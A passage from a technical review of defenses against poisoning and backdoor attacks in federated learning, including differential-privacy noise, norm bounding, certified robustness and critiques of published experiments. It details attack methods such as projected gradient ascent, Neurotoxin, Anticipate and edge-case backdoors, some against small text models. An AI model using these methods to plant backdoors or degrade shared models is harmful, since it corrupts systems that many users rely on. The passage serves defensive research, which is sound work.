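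The noise probably works by gradually weakening the backdoor. Each round, it slightly disturbs every parameter, which damages both the main task and the backdoor. Honest clients then repair the main task by training on their own data, but only the attacker repairs the backdoor, and clipping limits how much the attacker can repair in one round. None of these papers tested this explanation, but it would also explain why too much noise harms the main task, since honest clients could not repair the damage fast enough. It also fits the 2018 word-prediction test, in which honest clients had no later rounds to repair the damage. Noise of 0.1 in each of that model's 10 million parameters has a total length of over 300, enough to greatly damage ordinary predictions, yet the backdoor kept a quarter of its effect even though the attackers had shifted the model by at most 0.75.

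It also matters who adds the noise. When the server adds it to the average, the attacker can't avoid it. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise during its own training to hide its exact update from the server, but a compromised client can leave the noise out. Naseri and colleagues found that leaving it out made the backdoor more successful than with no defense, since the noise then weakened only the honest updates.

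Attackers who skip the noise risk detection if the server also looks for suspicious updates. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on digits, with 20% of each round's clients malicious and each of six detection methods, including Multi-Krum. Attackers who left out the noise were easier to filter out, while those who added it, as the rules required, got a weaker backdoor but blended in with the other clients. Noise on each update can therefore undermine a second defense that compares updates, and Li and colleagues built an attack, RING, that exploits this effect.

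### Why weak noise gives no guarantee

Differential privacy does give real protection against poisoning when the noise is large enough. The definition compares two training runs that differ in one client. For any set E of possible final models, it requires

P(model in E, with the client) ≤ e^ε · P(model in E, without the client) + δ

where ε measures how much one client can change the odds and δ is a small allowance for failure. The definition is about privacy, but E can be any set, including the set of all models that contain a certain backdoor. If honest training would produce such a model 1% of the time and ε is 0.1, then one attacker can raise the chance to only about 1.1%, whatever update it sends.

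Several attackers together are a different matter. A rule known as group privacy covers them by applying the definition once for each attacker, and the factors multiply. For k attackers the limit becomes

P(model in E, with k attackers) ≤ e^(kε) · P(model in E, with none) + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Ten attackers therefore weaken a guarantee of ε to one of 10ε, and the highest chance of a backdoor that the guarantee allows grows exponentially with ε. The table shows this limit when the chance without attackers is 1%. It ignores δ, which would loosen every limit somewhat.

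| ε | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 4 attackers | 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.63 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 12% | no limit |
| 3 | 20% | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 8 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Naseri and colleagues used ε values of 3 and 8 on their digit data. An ε of 3 puts a loose limit on one attacker and no limit on two. Even that is more than the theory guarantees for their experiment, because calculations of ε usually assume that clients are sampled randomly and that each has little influence because it seldom takes part, whereas their attacker took part in every round. The success rate of 6% is a useful measurement, but it doesn't follow from the guarantee.

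Weak DP is further still from a useful guarantee. At a bound of 5 with 30 clients, one client can shift the average by 0.17, nearly seven times the noise if its standard deviation is 0.025. Someone who knew all 30 updates could tell from the noisy average whether that client's update was included, with an error rate of about 1 in 2,300. An error rate that low requires an enormous e^ε. If 0.025 were the variance instead, the noise would be stronger and the error rate would be about 30%. Sun and colleagues meant to add only a little noise, so 0.025 is more likely the standard deviation.

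The privacy guarantee weakens further with each round because the losses add up. By simple addition, a mechanism with a given ε per round has a total of 300 times that ε after 300 rounds. Sharper accounting and random sampling reduce the total, but Naseri and colleagues point out that weak DP does not track it. The server adds the same noise every round and does not stop when the total loss gets too high.

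Weak noise may still stop backdoors in practice, even though it lacks a guarantee against the worst possible attack. However, the experiments tested only a few attacks. Without a guarantee, an operator who sees weak noise stop current backdoors has no mathematical reason to expect it to stop future ones.

### What a guarantee costs

Some researchers have tried to get a proof that holds against every attack, which they call certified robustness. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, derived one from differential privacy. Train the model many times, each time with fresh noise and fresh sampling, and average its confidence in each possible answer for some input. Let F_A be the average confidence in the top answer and F_B the average for the runner-up. Then the top answer stays the same for any number of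 attackers below

K = (1 / 2ε) · ln[ (F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

If δ is negligible, this is about ln(F_A/F_B) / (2ε). A smaller ε raises K directly, but it requires more noise, which lowers the model's confidence and brings F_A and F_B closer. Beyond some point, more privacy therefore reduces certified robustness.

In their digit experiment, with 200 clients and 20 per round, the best ε was about 0.63. The model kept an accuracy of 97%, and the certificate covered about four attackers. A more confident model would hardly have raised that number, because with their δ of 0.0029 the formula gives 4.5 even for a model that is always completely certain. The task, distinguishing 0s from 1s, was also very simple. For distinguishing airplanes from birds, the ε that certified the most attackers was about 0.15, which requires much heavier noise. The certificates also covered fewer attackers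 when the clients' data differed more, because the noisy model was then less accurate.

K is the number of attackers, not their share of the clients. Four attackers out of 200 clients is 2%, which is higher than the realistic fractions for phones, but if 0.01% of a billion phones are compromised, there are 100,000 attackers. Certifying an answer held with 99% confidence against that many would require an ε of about 0.00002. Larger populations make small values of ε easier to achieve, because the same noise hides one client among many more, but this value is thousands of times smaller than any ε in the experiments.

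The certificate also applies to the average over many trained models, not to the single model that an operator would normally deploy. Xie, Li and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate that average. An operator who did the same would need 1,000 times as much training. The runs can go in parallel, but each one uses the clients' data again and so adds to the privacy loss.

With few attackers, the measured damage came close to the worst that the proof allows, but with more attackers it fell well short. They take this to mean that either better attacks or tighter proofs remain to be found. Multiplying the malicious updates by 50 or 100 made little difference, as expected when the server clips them.

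*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method with the same first author, needs less noise but proves a narrower guarantee. After each round, the server clips the whole model, rather than each client's update, and then adds noise to the model. When training ends, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, which vote on the answer for each input. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, the method gives a radius, and the vote provably stays the same as long as the attacker's trigger changes its training images by less than that radius.

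The proof requires a convex loss, meaning roughly one with a single valley, which excludes ordinary neural networks. Xie, Chen and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, on digits, characters and loan records. The proof also requires all attackers to strike together in one round and behave honestly afterwards. The researchers suggest that the analysis extends to repeated attacks, but they did not prove it for a slow, steady attack that stays under the bound.

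With this method too, adding more noise enlarged the certified radius but made the model less accurate. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that CRFL could stop a newer and stronger backdoor attack once the noise was large enough for the certified radius to cover the trigger, but only with "a huge sacrifice on accuracy".

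## Do simple defenses stop untargeted poisoning at production scale?

Shejwalkar and colleagues think companies should worry more about untargeted attacks than about backdoors, because untargeted attacks can affect every user. They suggest that a firm might want to launch one if it would gain from a competitor's product being a few percentage points less accurate. Their experiments provide fairly good evidence that norm bounding works, but much weaker evidence for their bolder claim that plain averaging is also safe.

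### What controlling the clients would cost

The group's limits on realistic attackers (0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning) rest partly on cost. Model poisoning requires full control of each device, and phones cost about $25 each, not counting the work of breaking into them. At that price, buying enough phones to make up 0.01% of Gboard's billion installations would cost $2.5 million, and reaching the 25% that some earlier papers assumed would cost over $6 billion.

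Renting a network of hacked phones or hijacking a popular app might be cheaper, but the attacker would have to evade antimalware software and Android's own checks, and would need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the target app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such attackers could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the server too, in which case no server-side defense would help. The limit is higher for data poisoners because they don't have to break into anything.

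This argument is convincing for a system with a billion phones but less so for small systems, because the cost depends on the number of devices the attacker needs, not their share of the system. The group counts systems with about 1,000 or more clients as cross-device. In a system with 10,000 clients, 1% is 100 phones, which would cost $2,500. The group also assumes that the operator already keeps out fake accounts. If it doesn't, the attacker may not need to buy phones.

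The attackers differ in what they know as well as in their numbers. A data poisoner corrupts the data once, before training, and never sees the model being trained. Phones make predictions with a separate copy, so querying that copy doesn't help. A model poisoner sees the current model whenever the server selects one of its devices, and can design a new update each time.

### Three simulated systems

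Companies don't publish their federated data, so Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated three systems with public datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, grouped by writer. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of objects, and Purchase contains shopping records that the model sorts into 100 classes.

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
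| Clients per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Examples per client, on average | 20 | 50 | 37 |
| Local passes over the data | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Classes | 62 | 10 | 100 |

FEMNIST has only about 3,400 writers, so the group split each writer's images into ten unequal parts to get 34,000 clients. They also divided the other two datasets unevenly. The simulated populations are far larger than the 50 to 100 clients common in earlier work on untargeted attacks, and the server samples a small part of the population each round, as it would in practice. But they are still tiny compared with the number of people who use a phone keyboard, and none of the datasets contains text.

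### Attacking with wrong labels

The data poisoning attack gives training examples false labels. In the static version, the attacker numbers the C classes from 0 to C − 1 and changes each label y to C − 1 − y. On CIFAR-10, this labels airplanes (class 0) as trucks (class 9). In the dynamic version, the attacker trains a stand-in model on its own data and gives each example the label to which this model assigns the lowest probability. Neither version was better on every dataset, so the experiments used both. The dynamic version was weaker on FEMNIST when the attacker guessed the wrong network design for its stand-in.

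Unlike earlier attacks, theirs adjusts the amount of false data to the defense. More mislabeled examples produce an update with a larger norm, which does more damage, so the attacker uses as many as it can against plain averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean. It pools the data of all its clients, adds copies with a little random noise, and mislabels everything.

Against Multi-Krum, the attacker needs the opposite approach, because this defense rejects updates that lie far from the others. On FEMNIST, it discarded most malicious updates once they came from slightly more data than an average client has, but accepted most of those based on about ten images. The attacker therefore tries amounts of data from half to three times the average and keeps whichever does the most damage.

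### Projected gradient ascent

The model poisoning attack, projected gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. In a round where the server has selected at least one of its clients, the attacker does the following:

1. It trains honestly on the clean data of the clients it controls. This gives it a sample of honest updates, with average ū and average length τ. If the server uses norm bounding, the group assumes that the attacker knows the bound B and sets τ = B.
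2. It starts again from the current model w and trains on clean data in the wrong direction. Each step moves the parameters up the gradient of the loss, so the model gets worse. The result is a bad model, w′.
3. It takes the difference u′ = w′ − w and rescales it to length τ.
4. It tries a range of multipliers γ. For each one, it simulates the server's rule on its own sample of honest updates plus one copy of γu′ for every attacker in the round. It then picks the γ that moves the rule's output furthest from ū.
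5. Every attacker in the round sends γu′.

Step 4 depends on the defense. The malicious updates do nothing if γ is too small, and a robust rule rejects them if γ is too large. For Multi-Krum, the attacker looks for the largest γ at which the rule still accepts every copy of the malicious update. Norm bounding requires no search because no update longer than B gets through. Plain averaging has no limit, so the attacker multiplies its update by roughly 10²⁰.

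The group also ran three older model poisoning attacks. One adds a small, calculated shift to the honest average so that the result looks like normal variation. The other two push as far from the honest average as the rule allows, one in a fixed direction and the other in a direction adapted to the data.

Small simulations put projected gradient ascent at a disadvantage because they give the attacker less data than a real one would have. On FEMNIST, an attacker who controls 0.01% of clients has three clients with about 60 images between them, fewer than the number of classes. In a system with a billion phones, the same share would provide around two million images. The attacker could then estimate much better which direction hurts the model most, although the norm bound would still limit the size of its updates.

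### Results with the simple defenses

With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack in the realistic ranges reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point on any of the three datasets. When Shejwalkar and colleagues raised the fraction of compromised clients to 1%, which is 100 times their limit for model poisoning, accuracy still fell by less than one point in most settings.

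The defenses began to fail at 10% attackers. In theory, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum both tolerate up to about 25%, but they held up poorly even within that range. On FEMNIST, the trimmed mean did worse than norm bounding, for which the group lists no established guarantee, and on CIFAR-10 the two were about equal. The guarantees limit how far an attacker can pull the average in a round, but that limit can be loose enough to allow a lot of damage.

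The one-point figure comes from runs of 500 or 1,000 rounds, while production runs can be much longer. The group's 5,000-round test is less reassuring, even though its attackers had ten times the realistic share for model poisoning. Norm bounding lost up to five points, a loss the group considers valuable to a competitor and hard for an operator to notice. This was also the only test in which norm bounding did clearly worse than the rules that need more computation. A 5,000-round run at 0.01% is still needed. If the damage is proportional to the number of attacker appearances, the loss would be about half a point.

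Changing how much data honest clients held had no consistent effect. On CIFAR-10 with norm bounding and 1% of clients compromised, attacks did less harm when honest clients had more images, because their updates improved while the attacker's did not. On FEMNIST, the amount of data made no difference with any of the three robust rules. The group thinks FEMNIST is so easy that attackers can't affect the model much either way.

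### Accuracy and cost

The table adds two rules to the earlier comparison of accuracy on CIFAR-10 without attackers. It also shows how the server's work grows with the number of parameters (d) and clients per round (n).

| Rule | Accuracy | Server's work |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | dn |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% | dn |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | dn log n |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | dn² |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% | dn log n |
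| Bulyan (Krum-style selection, then trimming) | 81.1% | dn² |
| Krum | 46.9% | dn² |
| Majority vote on the sign of each change | 35.1% | dn |

Shejwalkar and colleagues list the computation for the plain average, norm bounding and the majority vote as d rather than dn, but the server still has to read n updates.

The trimmed mean's perfect score may not mean much, because the group matched the trimming to the number of attackers. With no attackers, the rule drops nothing and is the same as the plain average. A real server would have to trim some honest values every round, which might lower the accuracy.

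Methods that offer a formal certificate did poorly. CRFL, which adds noise to the whole model, reached 64.1%. An ensemble that trains many models on different groups of clients and combines their predictions by vote reached 74.2%, but it also requires much more memory on each client.

Multi-Krum's heavy computation matters more for larger models. In a round of 5,000 clients, it needs around 2,500 times as much arithmetic as averaging. For a model with a million parameters, this is about 10¹³ multiplications, which a modern data-center GPU can do in seconds, and the 5,000 updates fit in 20 gigabytes. With a billion parameters, the amount of computation is a much stronger objection. For small keyboard models, the more serious obstacle is that Multi-Krum conflicts with secure aggregation.

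### Limiting each client's data

The same experiments suggest that limiting how many examples a client may train on is an even simpler defense against data poisoning. The strongest label-flipping attacks used so much data that, on CIFAR-10, each malicious client held 50,000 false examples, as many as the entire honest training set. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times an average client's data a realistic maximum, since a phone can't process much more than that during a round. Within that limit, data poisoning had almost no effect on the robust rules, and its effect on plain averaging depended on the dataset.

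A limit like this is easy to enforce against a data poisoner, because the client's software is still intact and can stop counting at a fixed number. A model poisoner has replaced that software and can ignore the limit, so the server still needs a norm bound.

The group reports the size of the effect inconsistently. In one place, data poisoning with 0.1% of clients compromised lowered accuracy under plain averaging by about five points on FEMNIST, when each malicious client used 20,000 false images, 1,000 times an honest client's 20. In another place, the group calls the loss on FEMNIST negligible at 1,000 times the average amount of data, even with 1% of clients compromised. The introduction gives a loss of two points at 0.1%. A limit on data is probably still a good idea, but an operator who uses plain averaging can't tell from these numbers how much it helps.

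### Is plain averaging safe too?

In the abstract of the preprint, Shejwalkar and colleagues called federated learning highly robust "even without any defenses". When a leading security conference accepted the paper for 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues had changed this to "even when using simple, low-cost defenses". The main text still concludes that plain averaging reaches high accuracy under realistic attacks, and the introduction supports this with the following accuracies:

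| Plain averaging | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

It is hard to call a system highly robust when it loses ten points on FEMNIST and nine on Purchase. The results section instead reports that FEMNIST, starting from 82.3%, loses about two points to model poisoning and five to data poisoning. The two parts of the paper therefore differ on the size of both losses and on which attack is worse. Shejwalkar and colleagues left this conflict in the accepted version.

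A more basic problem is how they measured the damage. They define an attack's impact as

impact = (best accuracy in any round without the attack) − (best accuracy in any round with it)

Reporting accuracy from the best round works badly for an attack that destroys the model in one step. The group observes that plain averaging learns nothing more once the server has selected a single model poisoner. This is expected, because averaging in an update multiplied by 10²⁰ leaves nothing of the old model. The best round must then come before the server first selects an attacker, so the reported accuracy depends on how far training got by then.

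For rounds of 50 clients, as on FEMNIST, the usual sampling arithmetic gives the time this takes:

| Compromised fraction | Rounds with an attacker | Half of all runs have met one by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | round 139 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | round 14 |
| 1% | 39.5% | round 2 |
| 10% | 99.5% | round 1 |

At 0.01%, a typical run has well over 100 undisturbed rounds. If the model gets within two points of its best accuracy in that time, the attack's impact is two points, even though the model is useless for the rest of the run.

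This would also explain why model poisoning did much more damage to plain averaging at 1%, where training hardly gets started before the first attacker arrives. The conflicting FEMNIST figures might have the same cause, since the result depends heavily on the first attacker's randomly timed arrival. In one run in ten, the first attacker would arrive by round 22, and in another one in ten, none would have arrived by round 460.

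The group could argue that users would get the model from the best round, because a ruined model is easy to notice and a sensible operator keeps old copies. But the operator would have to test every version and restart training after each attack. The approach also works only if few rounds include an attacker. With 5,000 phones per round, which is within the range for production systems, 39% of rounds would include an attacker if 0.01% of phones were compromised, and half of all runs would be ruined by round 2. An operator could avoid this by throwing out updates with absurdly large norms, but that is a crude form of norm bounding.

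The number of attackers is also unclear. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, that is about three clients on FEMNIST, but half a client on Purchase and a tenth of a client on CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and colleagues don't explain how they handled fractions of a client. They may have made each selected client malicious with a probability of 0.01%, as if it came from a larger population, which would give two or three attacks per CIFAR-10 run on average. If they used one malicious client, the actual fraction on CIFAR-10 was 0.1%, and the server would have picked that client about 25 times.

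### What this changes for norm bounding

Most of this criticism does not apply to norm bounding. A clipped update can't wipe out the model, so learning continues after an attacker appears. The results at 1% are the most useful because they involve whole numbers of attackers: 10 on CIFAR-10, 50 on Purchase and 340 on FEMNIST. At that share, the first attacker normally arrives within the first three rounds, when the model has learned very little. The model came within a point of its normal accuracy, so it must have done nearly all of its learning under attack.

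If norm bounding works when 1% of clients are compromised, it should work at least as well against the same attacks at 0.01%. So it doesn't matter much how the experiments modeled 0.01% of 1,000 clients, which is a tenth of a client.

But using the best round's accuracy can still hide a slow decline. Suppose a model's accuracy peaks at 86% in round 600 and attackers then reduce it to 80% by round 1,000. By this measure, the attack has almost no impact, yet an operator who deploys the latest model because they can't measure accuracy well enough to spot the peak would lose six percentage points. The final accuracy, or the average over the last 50 rounds, would be a better test of an attack that lowers accuracy gradually.

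### Banks and hospitals

For cross-silo training, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning. They assumed that each organization trains on data from many people, such as bank customers, and that some of those people supply false data. They either spread the malicious contributors evenly over the organizations or concentrated them in a few. In simulations with 50 organizations on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks had no effect in either arrangement, even with plain averaging. Houmansadr, in *On the True Risks of Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, a talk about the same work, reported that this held for compromised shares of up to 10%.

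When the bad data is concentrated in a few organizations, the many others outvote them. It is harder to explain why the model also withstands bad data spread evenly across organizations. The group's explanation is that each organization has many honest customers who dilute the false data. But they let every malicious customer supply 100 times the average amount, and in their own example an organization has at most 50 customers, one of them malicious. If the average refers to one customer's data, about two thirds of the examples in every organization would be false. It is surprising that a model could learn normally from that, so either malicious customers supplied less data in practice or something else protected the model.

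They did not test model poisoning because they consider it impractical in this setting. Either an attacker would have to break into a bank with professionally maintained systems and stay there for the whole training run, or a participant would have to break its contract and risk criminal charges. They acknowledge that a strong financial incentive could lead some participants to collude.

This argument concerns only how likely such an attack is, not how well norm bounding would work against it. One dishonest organization in 50 makes up 2% of the participants in every round, 200 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. Over 500 rounds, its clipped updates could push the model by up to 10B, compared with 0.05B for an attacker controlling 0.01% of phones. Organizations that train together may also be competitors, and competition is the motive that Shejwalkar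 and colleagues gave for untargeted attacks. Their results for phones therefore shouldn't reassure a small consortium whose members don't fully trust each other.

### Fifty papers on defenses

If simple defenses do so well, why do so many papers propose complicated ones? Part of the answer is how researchers test them. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, went through 50 papers on defenses and identified six habits that can mislead:

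| Habit | How common |
|---|---|
| Testing on MNIST, a very easy set of handwritten digits | about 30% of papers |
| Giving all clients the same mix of data | about 50% |
| Using a slow training algorithm | about 40% |
| Leaving out cross-device systems | 76% |
| Using only simple attacks | about 40% |
| Reporting accuracy only for the model as a whole | 96% |

Some of these habits make defenses look better than they are. MNIST is so easy that a model trained on it stays accurate under almost any attack. Under the trimmed mean, the same attack lowered an MNIST model's accuracy by less than one point and a CIFAR-10 model's by 50. Random noise and flipped labels are weak attacks, so stopping them is little evidence that a defense would stop a stronger one.

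Other evaluation practices make attacks look more dangerous. In FedSGD, a client sends a single gradient each round instead of training for several passes, as in federated averaging, so the model needs many more rounds. Khan and colleagues trained an MNIST model in 50 rounds with federated averaging, where an earlier study had used 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. The same kind of attack lowered accuracy by two points with federated averaging and 15 with FedSGD, which gave attackers 40 times as many chances to poison the model. Small simulations in which 20% of clients are malicious similarly exaggerate the danger to federated learning on phones.

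By these standards, the experiments of Shejwalkar and colleagues do well in most respects. They used federated averaging, many clients, uneven data and attacks tailored to each defense. They fall short on the last item in the table, because they reported one accuracy figure for the whole model. An average loss of less than a percentage point could still be serious for some users. For example, if a letter makes up 0.5% of the test images, the model could misread it every time and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy.

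Overall accuracy can hide damage to less common classes. Khan and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained on ten times as many examples of one class as of each of the others. Without an attack, its overall accuracy was 68%, but its average accuracy across the ten classes was 52%. Under attack, these fell to 48% and 27%. The overall figure mostly reflected the common class, which lost less accuracy. None of the tests of norm bounding at realistic attacker fractions rules out this kind of uneven damage.

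### A larger test with text

Khan and colleagues also tested plain averaging on a much larger system than those tested in 2021. The clients were 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, each with their own posts. The server trained a small language model for 1,500 rounds, with 50 users per round. The attack did serious damage when 20% of the users, about 68,000 accounts, were malicious. It had no effect at low fractions, though the group gives the threshold as 5% in one passage and 2% in another.

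At 2%, about 950 of the 1,500 rounds would include at least one attacker, yet the model learned normally, so luck in the sampling can't account for this. The result seems to contradict the finding of Shejwalkar and colleagues that a single model poisoner ends learning under plain averaging. The two papers share two authors, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, so the second isn't a fully independent check on the first.

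The likely explanation is that the attacks had different strengths. The Stack Overflow attackers used Stat-Opt, one of the older attacks, which sends

u = −γ · sign(ū)

Here ū is again the average honest update. The attack pushes every parameter by the same amount, γ, against the direction in which honest clients are moving it. With one attacker among 50 clients, the average for parameter j becomes

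(49 · ūⱼ − γ · sign(ūⱼ)) / 50

With one attacker among the 50, the parameter moves the wrong way only if γ is more than 49 times as large as |ūⱼ|. With ten attackers, γ only has to be more than four times as large. A moderate γ would therefore do little damage with 2% attackers but a lot with 20%, which matches the results. But plain averaging doesn't limit γ, so a single attacker could make every parameter move the wrong way by choosing a large enough value. Stat-Opt normally picks γ to get past a robust rule, and Khan and colleagues don't explain how they set it when there was no such rule.

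The server's own training method may have helped too. Instead of adding the average update directly, the server used Adam, a common optimizer that changes each parameter by

α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the server's learning rate, m is a running average of recent updates, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant. If an enormous update arrives, m and √v both grow in proportion to it, so its size largely cancels out. Adam therefore limits how far one huge update can move the model in a single step, somewhat as a norm bound does. It isn't a reliable defense, though. The value of v stays high for a long time after such an update, which makes the honest clients' later steps very small, so an attacker might be able to stall training without wrecking the model.

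The Stack Overflow test therefore shows that a large system with many honest users can withstand one particular attack at up to 2%, and perhaps 5%. It doesn't show that an operator can do without a norm bound, because the attackers apparently didn't take advantage of plain averaging's lack of a limit on update size. It also leaves norm bounding untested against untargeted attacks on text, which is what phone keyboards learn from.

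## Why do backdoors on rare inputs survive a norm bound?

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors while staying within the norm bound, by choosing inputs that honest clients seldom or never hold. This seemed to contradict Sun and colleagues' earlier result in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* until Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues tested common and rare inputs side by side in *RoFL*.

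### Planes, Swedish sevens and a film director

Wang and colleagues call a set of labeled examples "p-edge-case" if each input has a probability of at most p in the ordinary data. The labels can be anything. They require p to be small but above zero, because inputs that never occur are easier to detect. To check that a candidate input is rare, the attacker runs ordinary inputs through a trained network, records the last layer's outputs, fits one Gaussian cluster per class, and calculates how improbable the candidate is under those clusters.

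Clipping was tested on three sets of rare inputs. The first had 784 training images of Southwest Airlines planes, made by rotating 245 photos found online, which the attacker labeled as trucks. The second had 660 handwritten 7s from Swedish church records, labeled as 1s, and the third had positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labeled as negative. The attacker mixed these examples with ordinary ones to keep its model accurate and the norm of its update small.

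One attacker took part in every tenth round, so it sent 1% of all updates for the photos and tweets, which had 10 clients per round, and 0.33% for the digits, which had 30. The server clipped updates to a length of 2, or 1.5 for the tweets. Clipping slowed an attacker who could only change its data, but did not stop it. An attacker who controlled its own training and kept its model within a set distance of the current one (2 for the photos, 1.5 for the digits) got past clipping and every robust averaging rule tested.

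The attacker with the Swedish 7s had much less influence than the one that Sun and colleagues had stopped. It could move the model by 2/30 = 0.067 in every tenth round, while the other attacker could move it by 0.1 in every round, which is about 15 times as much on average. (This is approximate because the server weighted clients by their number of examples.) The choice of target therefore mattered more than how far the attacker could move the model.

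Weak noise worked better than clipping. In the photo experiment, enough of it stopped the backdoor, although the paper's introduction lists it among the defenses that the attack overcomes. The noise also made the model less accurate, and accuracy fell more on correctly labeled Southwest planes than on airplanes in general.

### Common and rare targets side by side

Lycklama and colleagues chose a common and a rare target for each of two tasks:

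| | Digits | Photos (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 3,383 | 100 |
| Clients per round | 30 | 40 |
| Common target | 7s by 30 of the writers, labeled as 1s | Green cars, labeled as birds |
| Rare target | Swedish 7s, mostly with a crossbar, labeled as 1s | Southwest planes, labeled as trucks |
| One attacker's share of a round | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Green cars are fairly uncommon, since the attacker had only 30 images of them, but honest clients have many images of other cars that look similar.

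The attackers knew the norm bound and tried three ways to make their attack as effective as possible within it. The simplest was projected gradient descent, which Sun and colleagues had used.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) adds one line of code to an ordinary attack. It builds on the observation that a small number of parameters account for most of an honest update's norm. The attacker finds the parameters that changed the most in the previous round (the top 5% in *RoFL*) and avoids changing them, so later honest updates are less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

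Wen and colleagues' attack, Anticipate, simulates later rounds of honest training. The attacker uses its own clean data to simulate the honest clients, then adjusts its update to minimize the backdoor's total error over the simulated rounds. Having 100 images was enough for the simulation to improve the attack, even though real clients had 500 each.

Without a bound, one attacker could plant a backdoor on either kind of target in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits or 100 for the photos. Honest clients' updates almost completely removed the common backdoors within a few rounds, but the backdoor on Swedish 7s lasted for at least 200 rounds. With a bound, single-round attacks failed on both kinds of target.

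The results differed when the attacker took part in every round. The server set the bound at 1.5 times the median update length, or 0.24 to 0.86 for the digits and 1.96 to 2.81 for the photos. The attack on common targets never exceeded a 10% success rate, while the attack on rare targets reached 50% after 75 rounds for the digits and 500 rounds for the photos. Attackers who only poisoned their data also succeeded on rare targets, though less often. The easiest backdoor to plant was a label for images of pure random noise, and the model learned it almost perfectly in under 100 rounds.

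Common targets were safe only when there were few attackers. On the digits, the attack's success rate stayed near zero when attackers made up 6.6% of the participants in each round but passed 50% when they made up 26.7%. On the photos, it was low at 5% attackers and passed 50% when half of the participants in each round were attackers.

Lycklama and colleagues also turned common targets into rare ones by adding a small pattern of pixels to the images. Under the same bound, this raised the attack's success rate by more than 85 percentage points for the digits and 25 for the photos. An attacker who can alter the finished model's inputs therefore doesn't need to find a naturally rare target.

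This seems to conflict with the digit test by Naseri and colleagues, in which a bound of 3 cut a backdoor to 7% even though the attacker took part in every round. One possible explanation is that their trigger was a single white pixel. As an input to the network, a digit with one extra pixel is still much like an ordinary digit, whereas a digit with a larger pattern may not be. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits a mathematical argument in *Attack of the Tails*.

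### Why an unusual input needs a smaller change

Consider one layer of a network, which multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W. The attacker changes the weights by Δ. Its target input h must then produce an output that differs by some vector v, large enough to change the final answer. To go unnoticed, the change must leave the output for every honest input h′ as it was. So

Δh = v and Δh′ = 0

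Subtracting the second equation from the first gives Δ(h − h′) = v, and therefore

‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖v‖ / ‖h − h′‖

This holds for every honest input, so the nearest one determines the minimum weight change the attacker needs. If v has length 1, that minimum is 2 when the nearest honest input is 0.5 away, but only 0.1 when it is 10 away. Clipping limits how fast the attacker can build up Δ, so it protects inputs better when they are close to an honest input.

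The formula gives only a minimum, and a real attacker can tolerate small changes to honest outputs. *Attack of the Tails* also proves an upper limit on the change needed, for networks that can be fooled by slightly altered inputs. But that proof requires a layer with at least as many neurons as there are training examples, which is unrealistic for large datasets.

### Who corrects the model?

A small change helps the attacker only if it lasts, which in the toy model means that honest clients undo little of it each round. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving some of the rare examples, correctly labeled, to honest clients. The backdoor was strongest when the attacker held all the examples. It was weaker, but still fairly strong, when about 2% of honest clients held half of them, and weaker again when about 5% of honest clients held nine tenths. In the digit test by Sun and colleagues,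 honest clients also had correctly labeled examples of the backdoor inputs, which helps explain why clipping worked so well there.

Zhang and colleagues measured each backdoor's "lifespan", the number of rounds it keeps working more than half the time after the attacker leaves. The server always clipped updates, using the tightest bound that didn't hold back honest training. An ordinary backdoor that made the model mislabel one class of photos lasted 116 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 943 on CIFAR-100. Both datasets have the same number of images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so honest clients have about a tenth as many images of the target class to correct the model with. The comparison isn't perfect, because the CIFAR-100 model was also much less accurate.

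Rarity doesn't always protect a backdoor, though. When Wen and colleagues used tweets about Yorgos Lanthimos as one of the targets, the success rate after the last attack averaged only 30% with Anticipate and 27% with an ordinary attack. The director's name is rare, but honest clients have many tweets with the same positive words that appear around it, and training on those probably taught the model to read the Lanthimos tweets correctly as well. A backdoor's survival seems to depend on whether honest data affects the model's answer, which can happen even if no honest client holds the exact input.

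### Memorizing rare data

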